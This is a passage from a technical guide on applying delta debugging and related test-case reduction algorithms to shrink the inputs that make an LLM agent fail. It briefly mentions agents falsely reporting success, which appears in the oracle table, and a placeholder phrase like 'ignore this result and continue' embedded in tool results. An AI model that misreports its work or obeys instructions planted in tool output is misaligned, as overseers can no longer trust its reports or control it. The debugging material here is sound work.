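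4. Stop when every remaining element has a probability of 1.

The update in step 3 follows from Bayes' rule. If the failure disappears, ProbDD infers that it needs at least one element of S. Each element's probability p therefore becomes

p / (1 − product of (1 − pⱼ) over all elements j in S).

If S has only one element, the new probability is 1, so ProbDD keeps that element and never tries it again.

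The table shows ProbDD on the office agent, where the failure requires both the rule (3) and the memo (6). With a starting probability of 0.2, removing four or five elements gives the same expected reduction, and this version removes four.

| Current input | Removed | Verdict | New probability of the removed elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass | 0.34 |
| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass | 0.34 |
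| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | 1, 2 | Fail | Gone |
| {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 3, 4 | Pass | 0.60 |
| {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 5, 6 | Pass | 0.60 |
| {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 7, 8 | Fail | Gone |
| {3,4,5,6} | 3 | Pass | 1 |
| {3,4,5,6} | 4 | Fail | Gone |
| {3,5,6} | 5 | Fail | Gone |
| {3,6} | 6 | Pass | 1 |

One of the ten candidates is a repeat, so this takes nine oracle calls, compared with 16 for ddmin. *WDD* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces a harder example, a C program that crashes the GCC compiler. Five of the program's eight parts are necessary to cause the crash. ddmin takes 30 tests and ProbDD takes 15.

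ProbDD saves these tests by making assumptions that ddmin doesn't. One is that whether an element is needed doesn't depend on the other elements. Zhou and colleagues point out that ProbDD's result is 1-minimal only if this is true, and in programs it often isn't. A line that defines a variable may have nothing to do with the bug, but a reducer can't remove it until it has removed every line that uses the variable. Similarly, in an agent's history, a reducer may have to keep a tool's definition until it has removed every message that calls the tool.

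ProbDD also assumes that if the failure disappears, at least one of the removed elements was needed for it. This is false for non-monotone failures. Removing an opening tag without its closing tag can make the system reject the prompt, and ProbDD then raises the tag's probability even though the tag is unrelated to the failure. A random model also breaks the assumption. If a test passes by chance while an unneeded element is missing, that element's probability rises, and if it was the only element missing, it stays in the result permanently. ddmin tries removing such an element again each time it removes something else.

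### Replacing the probabilities with a counter

*Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) finds that most of ProbDD's calculations are unnecessary. It introduces a simpler version, CDD, which replaces the probability for each element with a single counter of how many times CDD has gone through the whole input. This counter alone determines how many elements CDD tries to remove at once.

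A counter is enough because the best block size shrinks by roughly the same factor after each pass through the input. If every element has the same small probability p of being needed for the failure, the best number to remove is about 1/p, and the probability that the failure needs none of them is about 1/e, or 0.37. An unsuccessful removal therefore multiplies p by about 1/(1 − 0.37), or 1.58, whatever p was. After each pass, p has risen by roughly this factor for all the remaining elements, so the next blocks should be about 63% as large.

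For 40 elements and a starting probability of 0.1, CDD uses block sizes of about 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Even if no removal succeeds, the five passes take 4 + 7 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 81 calls. For the office agent, with a starting probability of 0.2, the sizes are 4, 2 and 1, and CDD makes the same removals as ProbDD. Across 76 benchmarks, CDD performed as well as ProbDD.

Like ProbDD, CDD does not guarantee a 1-minimal result, and the chain of 40 messages shows how far from minimal the result can be. When CDD tries removing single messages from first to last, it can't remove 1 to 38, because each has a later reply that depends on it. It removes 39, fails to remove 40, and stops with 39 messages left. If it goes from last to first, it removes 39 down to 2 in a single pass and ends with the right two messages, 1 and 40. Later parts of an agent's history usually depend on earlier ones, so working backwards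 is a sensible default.

A developer can also use CDD for most of the reduction and then run ddmin on what is left. This restores the guarantee, provided the oracle's verdicts are stable, and adds few runs if only a few elements remain.

### Taking the length of elements into account

ddmin and ProbDD treat all elements alike, although one may be a single sentence and another a file listing of 8,000 tokens. Weighted delta debugging, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, gives each element a weight equal to its number of tokens. The weighted version of ddmin divides the input into blocks with roughly equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of elements. It ends by trying to remove every remaining element individually, which makes the result 1-minimal.

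The idea is that a longer element is more likely to contain something the failure needs, so ddmin wastes tests by repeatedly trying to remove it. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 32 C programs and 30 XML files and found that longer elements were less likely to be removed, with an average correlation between −0.14 and −0.83 depending on the file type and reduction tool.

The gains depended heavily on which tool used the algorithm. In HDD, which reduces a file's syntax tree level by level, the weighted version took 51% less time than ordinary ddmin and produced results 9% smaller. In Perses, which also uses the language's grammar to avoid invalid candidates, the weighted version took 7% less time and produced results 1% smaller.

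An agent's input may not follow the same pattern. In the office example, the travel policy is probably the longest element and has no effect, while the rule that helps cause the failure is a single line. File listings and search results can also be long and mostly irrelevant. If the longest elements are the easiest to remove, dividing the input by tokens has no clear advantage.

The weighted version of ProbDD looks more promising for agents. It chooses the removal expected to delete the most tokens, rather than the most elements. If a file listing of 8,000 tokens and a message of 50 tokens each have a 0.2 probability of being needed, trying to remove the listing saves 6,400 tokens on average, compared with 40 for the message. Removing the listing early also means every later run processes fewer tokens, whether or not long elements are more likely to matter. In the GCC example with eight parts,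 weighting reduced ProbDD's tests from 15 to 11. Across the 62 benchmarks, it reduced the time taken by 10–12%.

Tao and Xue's *Structure-Aware Delta Debugging with Geometric-Information Weights* bases each element's weight on the shape of its syntax tree instead of its number of tokens. In HDD, this cut reduction time for C programs by up to 15% compared with weighted ddmin. The gains were smaller for inputs with a simple structure, so they may also be small for a list of messages, which has a very simple structure.

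### Skipping tests that will probably pass

Always skipping subsets of a candidate that has passed is risky for prompts, because their failures are often not monotone, meaning a subset can fail even though the larger candidate passed. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* describes PMA, which skips these tests only some of the time and adjusts how often based on the results so far.

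PMA keeps a score M, which starts at 0. Each time a candidate fails, PMA checks whether that candidate is contained in a larger one that did not fail. If so, the failure contradicts monotonicity and M goes down by one; otherwise, M goes up by one. When monotonicity implies that the next candidate won't fail, PMA skips it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−M)). This probability is 50% at the start, 73% after one failure consistent with monotonicity, and 88% after two. If the first failure contradicts monotonicity, it drops to 27%.

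On 30 C programs, PMA ran 80.5% fewer tests than Chisel, a ddmin-based program reducer, and took 59.2% less time. PMA ran about 13% more tests than ProbDD but still took 22% less time, because ProbDD spends longer on calculations between tests. Those calculations take very little time compared with a model run, so ProbDD would probably cost less than PMA for an agent.

PMA can miss reductions when the assumption fails. In one program that exposed a bug in the Clang compiler, it skipped four candidates that would have failed, and its result was 1.3% larger than Chisel's. Three of the four were part of larger programs that ran correctly. Removing some `if` statements had allowed the compiler to optimize more aggressively, which exposed the bug. The fourth was part of a program that did not compile because a label was missing, and removing the code that used the label fixed this. PMA had counted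 the compilation error as evidence that smaller candidates would not fail either. For an agent, it would be safer to skip a candidate only if a larger one clearly passed, not if the larger one was unresolved.

The score also offers limited protection, because PMA can detect a violation of its assumption only in the tests it runs. After a few failures that fit the assumption, it skips most of the tests that could reveal a violation. Randomness in the model makes this worse, because if a large candidate passes by chance, PMA may skip many smaller candidates within it that would have failed. A developer who uses PMA on an agent should therefore turn skipping off at the end and test the removal of each remaining element.

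## Dividing an agent's input into removable elements

The choice of elements affects how many tests a reduction needs and what its result means. Suppose the office agent's memo is 40 sentences long. If the elements are whole documents, ddmin stops when only the rule and the memo remain. That result is 1-minimal even though 39 of the memo's sentences may be irrelevant to the failure. It shows only that the failure depends on something in each document.

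Very small elements cause a different problem, because removing them can leave invalid input that wastes oracle calls. Kumbhakern and Gopinath illustrate this with 49 characters of C code and an imagined compiler that crashes on any call to a function named `trace`. With single characters as elements, their reducer makes 111 oracle calls, 103 of them on code that doesn't compile, and leaves 36 characters. With whole words and symbols as elements, it makes 58 calls and leaves 34 characters. If it can also delete a bracketed group in one step, or only the two brackets around it, it makes 47 calls and leaves 25 characters.

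### Kinds of element

An agent's input already has divisions that a developer can use. The table lists them from large to small.

| Element | What removing it can break | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Later messages that mention it | Remove the document and the mentions together |
| Message | The reply to it, or a tool call that needs it as its result | Treat a call and its result as one element |
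| Tool definition | Earlier calls to that tool | Remove the calls first, then try the definition again |
| Instruction | An exception stated elsewhere | Keep a rule and its exceptions together |
| Sentence | Words such as "it" and "there" in the next sentence | Join the two sentences |
| Word | Grammar, and sometimes the meaning of the whole sentence | Split into words only at the very end |

Other divisions suit particular prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removes worked examples, for instance, and *SkillReducer* removes clauses.

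Splitting the input into words is rarely worthwhile until only a few sentences are left, because removing one word can reverse an instruction. For example, removing "not" changes the developer's instruction "do not mail reports to outside firms" to "do mail reports to outside firms". The agent may then mail a report to an outside firm for a reason that wasn't in the original input.

A compiler rejects most broken programs, but a model usually still acts on a broken prompt. If the rule mentions a memo that has been removed, one agent may look up the address in the directory while another makes one up. If the quarterly report itself is missing, the agent will probably ask for it, which leaves the test unresolved. Before starting a long reduction, it therefore helps to read a few candidates and check that a person could still understand them.

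### Combinations that an API rejects

Some removals produce a history that the model's API won't accept. Each tool call has an identifier, and its result must have the same one. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, the company's API returns an error if a call has no result immediately after it, or if text comes before the result in the same message.

OpenAI's API has similar rules. LangChain's *INVALID TOOL RESULTS* shows the API rejecting a tool result that doesn't answer an earlier call. Iyer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Need Help*, quotes the error for a call without a result. Users in another forum thread, *Responses API*, found that when a reasoning model makes a call, the API also requires the piece of reasoning that came with it.

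Claude models can reuse reasoning from earlier turns if the developer's code sends it back. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some models accept a block of reasoning only if the system prompt, the tool definitions and all the earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote it. Deleting one message can therefore invalidate the reasoning in every later turn. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause may be the missing reasoning rather than the deleted message. Where the API allows it, a developer can remove all the old reasoning first, check that the agent still fails on the remaining input, and then reduce that input.

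A rejected request never reaches the model, so it costs very little. A few lines of code can also detect most invalid candidates before they are sent. But skipping invalid candidates doesn't help ddmin find the valid ones, which requires dividing the input into elements that follow the rules.

### What to keep in place

The task statement should normally stay in every candidate, because without it the agent has nothing to do. The tools that the failure requires should also stay. For example, if the failure involves emailing a report, an agent without a mail tool can't reproduce it, so testing that candidate wastes a run.

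Instructions about the output format should stay if the oracle relies on them. Suppose the oracle reads the recipient's address from a structured record that the agent writes after each task. Without the instruction to write this record, the agent may still mail the old firm, but the oracle can't detect the failure.

However, the reduction never tests whether the failure needs the fixed parts. If the user asked the agent to send the report "as usual", those two words may have helped cause the mistake. Once only a few other elements remain, the developer can run a second, short reduction on the wording of the task. The first result is 1-minimal only with the fixed parts present, so a published result should list those parts.

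### Deleting an element or replacing it

A developer can replace an element with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting it. Some tools do this to save space in long sessions. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces old tool results with a note to the model that they were removed, but keeps the tool calls. LangChain's *Class ClearToolUsesEdit* documents a similar feature, and its example uses the placeholder "[cleared]". A tool result can also be empty, as in one example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

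A placeholder keeps the history valid, but it also draws the model's attention to the gap. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.9% on a measure that penalizes both overlooked lines and wrong answers. With a "missing line" marker in each gap, it scored 83.3%. Two other models improved more. These models date from early 2025 and were asked to look for gaps, so the size of the effect on an agent is unknown.

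An agent may be able to recover a cleared tool result by fetching it again. Suppose the office agent got the memo by reading a file, and the reducer replaces the result with "[cleared]". The agent may read the file again and mail the old firm. The oracle then reports a failure, and the reducer marks the memo as unnecessary even though the agent still read it. A developer can catch this by checking whether the agent fetched the missing text again, or prevent it by making the file unavailable during the test.

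The wording of a placeholder for a removed tool result can also affect the agent's behavior. Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as possibly untrusted, and Claude may refuse to act on them or ask the user to confirm them. A placeholder such as "ignore this result and continue" could therefore cause new behavior. An empty result or a short label is safer.

Deleting an element also shortens the input and moves everything after the gap closer to the beginning. Researchers disagree about how much length matters. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), adding 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered the scores of two small open models by up to 17% and 20%. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found almost no effect when the added text was neutral, such as random words or one repeated sentence. A model with 1.5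 billion parameters still found a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of such text at least 96% of the time.

The type of filler may explain part of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Liu's model scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Blank space is therefore a poor placeholder, at least for small models.

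A sentence that gave a different code for the same item hurt retrieval most in Liu's tests. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, five models found the right code at least 97% of the time without such a sentence, and between 25% and 52% of the time with one or more. Replacing the old firm's address with an invented one would create the same kind of conflict with the directory, so it would test how the agent chooses between two addresses rather than whether it needs the memo.

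Deletion is probably the better default for ordinary text, but where the API requires a result, the developer can leave an empty one. After the reduction, the developer can replace the deleted parts with neutral text of the same length and run the input again. If the failure disappears, it depends partly on length or position, and the short version doesn't fully represent the original.

### Hierarchical delta debugging

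Hierarchical delta debugging, or HDD, removes large elements first and then looks inside those that remain. It needs the input in the form of a tree. For an agent, the top level can be sessions, with messages below them and sentences below those. HDD then works as follows:

1. Run ddmin on the nodes at the top level. Removing a node also removes everything below it.
2. Delete the nodes that the failure doesn't need.
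3. Collect the children of all the remaining nodes and run ddmin on them together.
4. Continue down the tree until there are no more levels.

An invented version of the office agent remembers eight earlier sessions of eight messages each. Every session consists of a user's message, three tool calls, each followed by its result, and the agent's answer. All messages except the tool calls are eight sentences long, for a total of 320 sentences. The agent misdirects the report only if both the rule and the old address are present. The rule is the third sentence of the user's message in session 3, and the old address is the sixth sentence of the second tool result in session 6. The API rejects a tool call or result without its counterpart, so each pair is a single node in the tree.

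| Level | Nodes before | Nodes after | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Messages, with each call and its result as one node | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Sentences | 16 | 2 | 23 |

HDD reaches the two sentences in 57 calls, with the tool call still in place because the second sentence is part of its result.

Without the tree, ddmin does much worse on the same 64 messages. It also finds the right two sessions in 16 calls, because its blocks happen to match the session boundaries. After that, every block of four or two messages separates a call from its result. ddmin makes another 83 calls, 72 of which the API rejects, and ends with 13 messages. Ten of these are calls and results unrelated to the failure. The remaining set is still 1-minimal, since no single message can be removed on its own.

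Almost all of the benefit here comes from joining each tool call to its result. If all eight messages in a session were independent, ddmin would follow the same path as HDD and need no more test runs. The gain should therefore be smaller for plain text than for a history full of tool calls.

One pass of HDD does not guarantee a 1-minimal result, because HDD never returns to higher levels of the tree. If the tool definitions are at the top level and the calls are further down, HDD can keep a tool's definition, then remove all the calls to that tool and leave the definition in the result. A variant called HDD* repeats the whole process until a pass removes nothing, so its result is 1-minimal over all the nodes in the tree.

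Misherghi and Su introduced HDD in their 2006 paper *HDD* and tested it on C programs that crashed GCC and XML files that crashed Mozilla. On the GCC crash that Zeller and Hildebrandt had studied, HDD took 86 tests and ddmin took 680, and the results were about the same size. On another program, HDD took 144 tests and left 57 tokens, while ddmin took 3,727 tests and left 102. Repeating HDD reduced the 57 tokens to 19, because variables that the first pass had to keep were no longer used and could be removed. ddmin's result for this program was so garbled that a newer version of GCC reported a syntax error. A prompt cut down to fragments could have the same problem when used as a regression test, since the next model may handle the fragments differently.

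The difference was larger on a 433-line XML file. ddmin ran out of memory on a 4 GB machine when it worked on single characters. When it worked on lines, it took 1,092 tests and left 92 lines, many of them empty pairs of tags. HDD left eight lines after about 125 tests.

### Inferring the structure from the failing input

HDD usually gets its tree from a grammar, which may not exist for the format in question. AutoDiDact, Kumbhakern and Gopinath's 2026 tool, works out a tree from the failing input and the oracle alone:

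1. It looks for a neutral word, which is a piece of text that preserves the failure when inserted between units but not inside them. In the `trace` example, the compiler still crashes with a space before the opening bracket, but not with a space inside the name or an "@" before the bracket. The places that accept a space mark the boundaries between units.
2. It looks for delimiter pairs, such as brackets or XML tags. Adding an extra pair of brackets around `(count)` preserves the crash, while adding only one bracket does not. AutoDiDact accepts a pair after seeing this contrast in two places.
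3. It builds a tree from the pairs and reduces it level by level. It can delete a whole group, or unwrap it by deleting only the delimiters.
4. It shortens each remaining name everywhere at once. In the example, this turns `count` into `t` and cuts the code from 25 characters to 17.

Kumbhakern and Gopinath tested AutoDiDact on 125 inputs in 18 format families. It found a neutral word in all 74 text inputs, always a space, and in one of the 51 binary inputs. On these 75 inputs, its results were on average 83% smaller than those of delta debugging on single bytes, with 37% fewer oracle calls. On inputs of at least 10 KiB, the results were 98% smaller, with 87% fewer calls. On inputs below 1 KiB, they were 30% smaller but required 79% more calls, about half of which were used to work out the structure.

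Where a grammar exists, using it still saves many calls. On 50 inputs, AutoDiDact needed 3.85 times as many calls as HDD with a grammar to produce results of about the same size.

None of the 125 inputs was a prompt, and AutoDiDact would probably work poorly on one. Its search for a neutral word usually takes nearly 300 calls, or nearly 1,500 runs at five per verdict, all on inputs at least as long as the original. The search also relies on a stray character in the wrong place making the failure disappear. Most models can ignore an extra "@", so the failure would persist almost anywhere the character was inserted, and AutoDiDact would fall back to working on single bytes.

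Developers of agents rarely need to infer the input's structure, because message boundaries, call identifiers and tags already provide a tree. It is still useful to unwrap elements, such as by removing the tags around a document while keeping its text, and to shorten names, such as by replacing a long file path with a short one. The path has to change in every message at once, or the agent may look for a file that has a different name in other messages.

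## Testing whether the same failure is still there

ddmin keeps removing elements for as long as the oracle reports a failure. If the oracle accepts the wrong kind of failure, or accepts a candidate because of one unusual run, the rest of the search builds on that mistake.

### How a reduction slips to another failure

In the office case, the tool for looking up addresses always stayed in place. Suppose the developer instead makes it the ninth and last element and defines the failure as "the bookkeepers did not receive the report". ddmin first tests elements 1 to 4. Without the memo or the directory, the agent has no address, so it asks the user for one and sends nothing. The bookkeepers did not receive the report, so the oracle counts this as a failure and ddmin discards the other five elements. Two tests later, only the instruction to keep mail short and friendly is left.

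With the original input, the agent mailed a report to the wrong firm. With the reduced input, it has no address and correctly asks for one. *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes the same problem in ordinary programs, where a shortened input may produce a different error that is correct for the new input. If the failure is defined more narrowly as "the report went to the old firm's address", the first candidate is unresolved, and ddmin goes on to find the rule and the memo. Testing the bare request, with every element removed, would also have exposed the mistake, because it fails under the broad definition.

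Holmes, Groce and Alipour, in *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, define slippage as a reduction that produces a test that detects a different set of faults. To measure it, they planted two bugs at a time in a small Python program and reduced 7,500 failing tests with ddmin. Slightly over 8% of the tests slipped, but the risk depended heavily on the bugs. Most pairs never lost a bug this way, while for some pairs up to 83% of the reductions slipped.

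On 113 tests of Mozilla's JavaScript engine, three reductions (2.7%) slipped, compared with an estimated 23% in an earlier study of the same engine. Holmes and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's more powerful reducer, which also removed single characters and simplified the code. Reducing an agent's input word by word may carry a similar risk, because it creates many more candidates that could fail in a new way.

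One remedy is to reduce the same input several times, testing the blocks in a different random order each time. Another is to remove part of the first result from the full input and, if the rest still causes the failure, reduce that too. In the earlier example with two sources of the old address, the first reduction returned the rule and the memo. The full input still causes the failure without the rule, and a second reduction finds the message that states the address outright.

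In the Python program, this second method recovered the lost bug in 56% of the slipped tests, compared with 33% for ten reductions in random order. In the three slipped JavaScript tests, it recovered no lost bugs, and the random orders recovered one. Repeated reductions also found new bugs. The 113 original tests exposed eight distinct bugs, their ddmin results exposed seven, and the results of the random orders exposed ten. *Reducers are Fuzzers* also notes that reductions often trigger unrelated bugs, so the transcript of any candidate on which the agent does something else wrong is worth saving.

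### Candidates for which the oracle is no longer valid

MacIver (2019) names slippage and validity as the two basic problems in writing an oracle. The validity problem is that an oracle can be correct for the original input but wrong for the inputs a reducer creates. MacIver's example is a test that compiles a C program at several optimization levels and compares the outputs. A difference points to a compiler bug only if the program avoids undefined behavior, meaning code for which the C standard prescribes no result. A reducer can easily introduce undefined behavior into a valid program. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) similarly warns that, with randomly generated tests, a candidate that breaks a precondition may fail "for the wrong reason".

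For agents, this problem arises whenever the failure is a broken rule. Suppose a manager must approve every report before the office agent sends it, and the agent sends one without asking. If ddmin removes the approval rule, the agent still sends it without asking, and the oracle still reports a failure. But nobody has told the agent to ask, so it has done nothing wrong. ddmin will almost always remove such a rule, because the agent is even less likely to ask without it.

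The developer should therefore keep any instruction that makes the behavior a failure. The misdirected report is a failure even without such an instruction, because the old firm's address is wrong regardless of what the agent has read.

### The same failure with a different cause

An oracle that recognizes the right failure may still accept an input that fails for a different reason. *SEDCoT*, the system that translates COBOL programs, illustrates this with a program that crashes on "abc" because of one bug and on "ab" because of another. If the oracle only checks for a crash, delta debugging can shorten "abc" to "ab", and the developer then sees only the second bug.

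SEDCoT addresses this risk by delaying the reduction. The model first tries to repair the program using the full failing inputs, and gets reduced ones only in the last round. With four models, the translated programs passed 58–72% of the test cases on average, compared with 48–59% when the last round also used full inputs. Reduced inputs therefore helped despite the risk, but this comparison doesn't show how much the delay contributed.

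For ordinary programs, a more specific oracle can often solve the problem, for example by counting only crashes at the same place in the code. An agent's failure has no such location, but a developer can check where the agent got its information. If the target failure is "the agent read the old address in the memo and mailed the report there", a candidate in which the agent gets the address from another message no longer counts.

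An oracle can also be too specific. If it requires the misdirected mail to have exactly the same text as the original, ddmin will keep the instruction to write short, friendly mail, because removing it changes the wording. The reduced input then contains instructions that affect the mail's style as well as those that affect its recipient, and the developer has to separate the two by hand.

### Exact checks, model judges and human labels

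*Reducing Compiler and Interpreter Bugs* gives each type of compiler failure its own check, and warns against using a check written for one type on another. The table lists checks for some common agent failures.

| Failure | What the oracle checks | What it must exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mail to the wrong person | The recipient in the call to the mail tool | The agent sends nothing |
| Deletion of the wrong file | The file exists before the run and not after it | The file was missing from the start |
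| Endless repetition | The same call, with the same arguments, five times in a row | The agent reaches the step limit while making progress |
| False report of success | The agent says it sent the mail, but the log has no successful call | The agent admits that it could not send the mail |

Simple code can perform the first three checks. These exact checks take little compute and always return the same result for the same transcript, but the developer has to decide whether to check the tool call or the final state. An agent might mail the report to the old firm, notice the mistake and then mail it to the bookkeepers. The first call was wrong, but the bookkeepers have the report at the end. The oracle should check the call if the concern is that outsiders saw the figures, or the final state if the concern is that the bookkeepers lack the report.

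The last row of the table also requires understanding the agent's message. A developer can use a model judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and answers a question about it. The question should be as narrow as an exact check. A broad question such as "Did the agent handle the request badly?" risks slippage. It is safer to have the judge choose among the target failure, some other problem and no problem, which correspond to the verdicts fail, unresolved and pass. If nobody knows the correct answer to a task, the majority answer from several runs can sometimes be used instead.

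People are too slow to judge hundreds of candidates, but they can check the automated judge beforehand on a sample of transcripts. The sample should include transcripts from reduced inputs, because reduced inputs produce behavior that full inputs rarely do. If the judge reports no failures in 50 transcripts that lack the target failure, its false alarm rate is probably below 6%.

People can also read the transcripts of the candidates that ddmin accepts, since those determine the rest of the search. In the office case, ddmin accepted only four of the 16 candidates it tested. Reading four transcripts takes a few minutes and would catch most slippage.

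### Several runs for each verdict

So far, the examples have assumed that the agent does the same thing every time. If it doesn't, the developer can run each candidate N times and accept it if the target failure occurs at least K times. If the true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent, the probability of acceptance is

the sum of C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i) for i from K to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The table gives this probability for three rules.

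| True failure rate | 1 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | below 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

With N = 5 and K = 3, a candidate that fails 10% of the time has less than a 1% chance of acceptance. But over 40 independent tests of such candidates, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 29%. More runs help with candidates whose failure rate is far from the threshold, but not with one exactly on it. A candidate that fails 60% of the time still has a roughly even chance of acceptance under both the second and third rules.

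Developers should measure how often the full input fails before choosing a rule. If it fails in only 30% of runs, a rule requiring at least 3 failures in 5 runs would accept the unchanged input only 16% of the time, and the reduction would make little progress. Requiring at least 4 failures in 20 runs would accept it 89% of the time, and would accept a candidate that fails in 5% of runs only 1.6% of the time. Rare failures therefore take more runs per candidate to reduce.

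Under "3 of 5", testing can stop once three runs have finished without the failure, because the remaining runs can't change the verdict. For a candidate that fails 10% of the time, this cuts the average from 5 runs to 3.3. A developer can get this reduction by starting three runs at once and adding the others only if needed.

### What wrong verdicts do to the result

Wrongly accepting a candidate is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose the agent mails the old firm in 10% of runs without the memo, and ddmin happens to accept a candidate that lacks it. ddmin never restores the memo. If later removals don't raise the failure rate, each further candidate has less than a 1% chance of acceptance, so the search soon stops. The developer gets a large input that rarely causes the failure and lacks one of the two elements that caused it originally.

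A wrong rejection leaves an unnecessary element in place. If the failure rate stays at 60% without that element, the "3 of 5" rule rejects its removal 32% of the time. ddmin often retries the removal after removing something else, and the probability of two such rejections in a row is only 10%. It doesn't retry removals rejected in the last round, so some unnecessary elements can remain in the result.

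Because of these errors, 1-minimality becomes a statistical claim. It means only that when any single element was removed, the failure occurred too rarely in a few runs to reach the threshold. The failure may still occur without that element but less often, or it may occur just as often and have fallen below the threshold by chance.

A model judge adds errors of its own. Let s be the probability that the judge recognizes the target failure, and f the probability that it reports the failure when it is absent. The judge then reports a failure in a share

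q = p · s + (1 − p) · f

of the runs, and q replaces p in the formula for acceptance. Take a judge that is right 90% of the time in both cases. For a candidate that really fails in 10% of runs, q is 18%. "3 of 5" now accepts this candidate with a probability of 0.044 instead of 0.009. Over 40 such tests, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance rises from 29% to 83%.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge always classifies a request for an address as the target failure, all five runs will give the same wrong verdict, and no threshold will help. A reduction is likely to encounter consistent errors like this because it tries many unusual inputs and keeps the ones the oracle accepts.

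### Lucky verdicts and fresh runs

Groce and Holmes, in *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, compare this problem to publication bias in science. If journals print only positive results, some of them will be flukes. A reducer similarly keeps candidates that appear to fail often enough and discards the rest. Groce and Holmes often saw delta debugging turn a test that failed almost every time into one that failed only once in 10 to 20 runs.

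Their remedy is to repeat successful experiments. A candidate that passes the threshold must pass it again in fresh runs, up to a chosen number of times, and is rejected the first time it misses. With two rounds of "3 of 5", a candidate that triggers the failure 10% of the time is accepted with a probability of about 0.00007, and the chance of any wrong acceptance in 40 tests drops from 29% to 0.3%. Most candidates never reach the second round, so the repetition adds only a modest number of runs. However, it causes more wrong rejections when the failure is unreliable. A candidate that triggers the failure 60% of the time is now accepted with a probability of only 0.47, though one that triggers it 90% of the time still has a probability of 0.98.

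The final input needs fresh runs because ddmin selected it for failing often enough during the search, so the search runs tend to overstate its failure rate. Twenty fresh runs give a fairer but still rough estimate. If 18 of them fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If a version with one element removed never fails in 20 fresh runs, its true failure rate is probably below 14%. That is strong evidence that the removed element matters if the final input fails 90% of the time.

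### ND3MIN, a version of ddmin for random programs

*Minimizing GUI Event Traces* (Clapp, Bastani and colleagues, 2016) builds repeated runs into ddmin. Its algorithm, ND3MIN, shortens sequences of random taps that lead to a particular screen in an Android app, with reaching that screen taking the place of the target failure. It tests blocks and complements in the usual order, but accepts a candidate only if it reaches the screen in at least 18 of 20 runs.

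In one food delivery app, a dialog asking for the user's address appeared on about half of all first launches. ND3MIN reduced 500 taps to three that reached the login screen in all 20 final runs. When the dialog did not appear, the first tap opened the login screen and the other two had no effect. When it did, the first tap typed a space, the second closed the dialog and the third opened the login screen. Clapp and colleagues then applied ordinary ddmin, running each candidate once, and it removed one of the three taps. The remaining two reached the login screen in only 6 of 20 runs.

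They define a weaker form of 1-minimality for such results. A sequence is approximately 1-minimal, for a bound b and a tolerance ε, if

- its true success rate is at least b − ε, and
- removing any single tap gives a true success rate below b.

The tolerance is necessary because no fixed number of runs can reliably separate a rate of exactly b from one just below it.

With b = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a single accepted candidate has a more than 95% chance of meeting the first condition, given the success rates they had measured on other sequences. But a reduction makes many such decisions, and after 20 of them the simplest guarantee falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They could not easily prove a stronger guarantee, so they tested each final sequence in 20 more runs.

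Some results proved unreliable in these final runs. Reducing each of 49 target screens with two ways of scheduling the runs gave 98 results. Of these, 90 succeeded in at least 18 of the 20 final runs, while the worst succeeded in only seven. The results averaged three to five taps. For the commercial apps, a reduction took about 24 hours with 15 emulators running in parallel.

For 8 of the 28 commercial app screens, ordinary ddmin shortened ND3MIN's result further. The average length fell from 8.75 taps to 6.25, but the average number of successes in 20 runs fell from 17.25 to 9.38. In one case, a single lucky run led ddmin to remove one tap from a sequence of 11, which reduced the successes from 18 to 1.

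### Comparing failures statistically

ND3MIN counts how often something happens, but a random system can also fail in several different ways. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), by Pablo Valle, Shaukat Ali and Aitor Arrieta, addresses both problems in software that controls machines. The basic version of their method works as follows:

1. Run the original input 30 times and group the failures into clusters with similar measurements, such as where a rover left its track. The largest cluster becomes the target failure unless the developer chooses another.
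2. Remove everything that comes after the failure.
3. Remove the first half of what remains and run this candidate 30 times.
4. Accept the candidate if the target failure occurs often enough and its measurements resemble the original ones.
5. After an acceptance, move the starting point later. After a rejection, move it earlier. Halve the distance each time and return to step 4 with the new candidate.

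Two tests determine whether to accept a candidate. The first compares odds, meaning the number of runs with the target failure divided by the number without it. The original's odds may be at most 1.68 times the candidate's. For example, if the original produces the failure in 18 of 30 runs, the candidate must do so in at least 15. The candidate may produce the failure more often than the original by any amount.

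The second is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both inputs together to see whether one set tends to be higher. The candidate passes if every comparison gives a p-value above 0.05. A pass means only that the test found no clear difference, and it may miss a real difference if the target failure occurs in just a few runs.

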